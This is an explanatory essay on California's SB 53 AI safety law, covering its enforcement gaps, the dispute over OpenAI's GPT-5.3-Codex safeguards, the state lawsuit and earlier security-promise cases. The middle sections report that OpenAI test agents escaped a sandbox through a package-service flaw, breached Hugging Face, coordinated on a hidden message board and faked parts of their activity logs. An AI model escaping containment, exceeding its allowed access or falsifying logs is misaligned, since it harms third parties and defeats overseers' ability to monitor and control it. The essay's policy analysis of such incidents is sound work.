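| Danger thresholds | Where to set them | A description of how it defines and assesses them |
| Outside testers | Whether to use them, and how much | A summary, for each new model, of how far they were involved |
| Changes | When and how to rewrite the framework | Publication of any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
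| Redactions | What to black out to protect trade secrets or security | A description of the redaction and the reason for it, and a full copy kept for five years |
| Public statements | What to promise | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or about following the framework |

The rule on public statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception. A developer that honestly misread its own framework might therefore owe a penalty for breaching it, but not for wrongly announcing that it had complied.

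Read literally, the 30-day rule would let a developer drop a safety test on June 1, release an untested model on June 2 and tell the public at the end of the month. The attorney general could argue that leaving the old framework online in the meantime was misleading, but the legislature could have avoided that argument by requiring developers to publish changes before acting on them.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The legislature didn't explain how to count violations, so a company that ran one model for 90 days without a promised safeguard might have committed one violation or 90. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises, notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion.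 To a company that size, $1 million is like $1 to a household worth $730,000.

### Is the minimum too low?

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, argues that a company could comply with SB 53 by announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company could also drop any promise by publishing an update. And SB 53 wouldn't require a company to do anything about a catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already in use.

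The first of these criticisms goes slightly too far. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." The attorney general could argue that a page saying the company does nothing doesn't meet that definition. But a company could easily avoid that problem by including a few weak protocols. The other two criticisms look right. A developer has to reduce a risk only if it committed to doing so in its framework.

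Supporters answer that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and it lets public officials check their claims. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, has said the lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength because the technology changes so fast. Ball advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, and one of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

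The argument depends on officials being able to verify what companies tell them, and so far they have few ways to do so. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws in California, New York and Illinois are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. In California, ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that reviewed the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported. Ziosi and colleagues want California to improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that officials learn enough about serious incidents.

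### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its best-known safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and promises safeguards at each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company couldn't rule out that the model could automate serious hacking.

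The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping a required safeguard against misalignment, which includes a model deceiving its developer, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. It argued that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to trigger the safeguard. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53," according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It maintained that the safeguard applied only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that the model hadn't shown such autonomy.

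OpenAI had published this interpretation on the day of the release, in a note near the end of the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It conceded that the existing wording could suggest that any internal deployment of a model rated High for cybersecurity needed the safeguard, whether or not the model was autonomous. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

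Some independent evidence suggests that the wording was unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's summary of the 2025 version, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating for large-scale internal use, but adds the word "probably." But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher cites two more outside analysts who agreed.

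OpenAI's claim about the model's autonomy is harder to accept. The company admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reported that US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours on difficult hacking tasks. The testers may have guided the model, so this doesn't prove it could work alone. But OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use wasn't an adequate safeguard against these risks. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI probably violated it.

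A judge might have to decide what an unclear framework means under SB 53. Courts often read unclear wording in a contract against the party that wrote it. If they read frameworks the same way, a developer would gain little by calling its own promise ambiguous. But a framework isn't a contract, and no court appears to have considered whether the rule applies to one.

There is also some doubt about which document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, uses a threshold very close to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If OpenAI published that framework to satisfy the law, breaking the Preparedness Framework wouldn't automatically violate SB 53. A false statement about either document still could, because the law bans misleading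 claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

The accusation doesn't appear to have led to a penalty or a lawsuit under SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages.

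The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then apparently worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with the help of stolen login credentials. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

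The scale became clearer in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators covered only 18 days and agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

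### Why California didn't require a report

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why that was at least arguable. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth applies only when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior," and thereby demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

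KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the law's text better. OpenAI designed the test to find out whether its agents could hack, but apparently not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs are good evidence that they had, but that evidence came out more than two weeks after Snow's testimony. The main obstacle to calling the incident reportable is now the condition about catastrophic risk, and a careful official could defend either conclusion about whether the attack met it. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the damage was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. The state could answer that the condition concerns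 the risk the incident revealed, and that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. A report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests. The public learned far more about this incident from what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose.

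### Did OpenAI cross its own line?

A developer may breach its framework in an incident that it doesn't have to report. As Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, several AI safety advocates argued after the attack that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

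A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the attack but conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The agents might, for example, have to take over the core of an operating system to meet that condition. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

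The attack also weakened OpenAI's February defense that misalignment safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cyber capability, and the attack lasted about two and a half days, which suggests long-range autonomy. So the safeguards seem to have been required even on OpenAI's reading, unless the company could show that a test doesn't count as large-scale internal deployment. That may be its best argument, but it would mean that the promised protection didn't cover some of the riskiest work the company does.

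### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

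The complaint's caption cites two older laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which lets officials ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the community. The caption and the complaint's introduction don't cite SB 53, and neither do the press accounts, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026).

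SB 53 could still matter to the case because a violation of almost any other statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state could use a breach of SB 53 to support that claim without asking for SB 53's own penalty. The state also alleges in the introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its testing was safe, an accusation that would fit SB 53 well. But the claims in the caption don't depend on SB 53, and the legislature expressly left other legal remedies in place when it passed the law.

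The older laws also give the state more remedies. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a great many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

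The nuisance claim also doesn't depend on any promise, so OpenAI can't win just by showing that its framework was vague. The state has to show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangered the public. But most of the harm the state fears, such as an attack on a power grid, hasn't happened. In 2017 another California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, but that paint was already in homes. A judge may be less willing to treat a risk of future hacking the same way.

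OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Its claim to have engaged constructively is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas, and the court may have to settle who is right. The case had barely begun by early December, since a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

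### What happened to earlier security promises

Regulators were punishing companies for false promises about security long before SB 53. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The agency can act before anything goes wrong. In 2002 Microsoft settled charges that it had exaggerated the security of its Passport login service, although the FTC hadn't alleged a breach.

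The FTC can bring a deception case over a company's claim about a technical standard. Henry Schein Practice Solutions advertised that its dental software encrypted patients' data to an industry standard. The FTC alleged that the company knew its method was weaker than the encryption standard NIST recommended, and the company paid $250,000 in 2016. In 2020 Zoom settled charges that it had advertised end-to-end encryption, which would prevent even Zoom from reading a call, while holding keys that could give it access. Zoom paid no fine, because the FTC usually can't impose one for a first deception. The FTC can fine a company that breaks a settlement order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking one.

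In these examples, the promise was definite enough to prove false. A promise to follow a flexible framework is harder to test, and the best-known attempt to test one ended without a final answer. SolarWinds, a Texas company that sold software for managing computer networks, learned in 2020 that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which as many as 18,000 customers had installed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief in October 2023.

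The SEC relied heavily on a security statement on SolarWinds' website, in which the company claimed to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, require strong passwords and limit employees' access to what their jobs needed. The SEC alleged that one password had been "solarwinds123" and that employees knew these claims were false.

In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case but let the fraud claims over the security statement go ahead. The statement included the promise about NIST's framework, but the judge relied mainly on what it said about passwords and access, which was much easier to compare with what SolarWinds had done. He dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company praised its own security, because courts treat such general boasts as "puffery" that sensible investors don't rely on. The SEC dropped the case in November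 2025 before a trial, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had followed the framework or what following it would have involved.

### Does it pay to promise less?

These rulings give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. SB 53 adds another, because a developer can owe a penalty for breaking a specific promise, such as to stop work when a model scores above 50 percent on a test, but will rarely owe anything if it has promised only to "take appropriate measures."

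Anthropic's behavior is the best evidence that companies respond to this incentive. Gallagher judged its Responsible Scaling Policy to have been the strongest commitments from any large developer. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards for them. If she is right, Anthropic left its detailed promises in a policy that SB 53 doesn't enforce, and the law covers only the vaguer ones.

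In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. This is weaker evidence against SB 53, because the promise was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company dropped it because it couldn't bind itself while rivals were "blazing ahead." Because SB 53's penalties are capped at $1 million, competition probably explains more of the general retreat from firm commitments than the law does.

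Precise promises can also distort testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because admitting that they had those capabilities could have forced a costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Any company whose safeguards depend on a test result faces the same pressure. OpenAI faced it when it concluded from substitute tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

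But a precise promise lets outsiders catch a company breaking it. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but if xAI had done this six months later, with the rule in its legally required framework, the attorney general could have shown a judge a score above the stated limit, which wasn't available in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

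Legislators can give developers less reason to be vague by setting part of the standard themselves. Gallagher compares AI frameworks with company accounts, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal agency oversees the board. California could start with less, by requiring thresholds specific enough for an outsider to check and making developers announce a weaker promise before relying on it. After the attack, OpenAI asked the state to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Stricter rules for all developers would also answer Kaplan's complaint, at least among companies California can regulate, because a developer that kept a firm promise would no longer be the only one bound by it.
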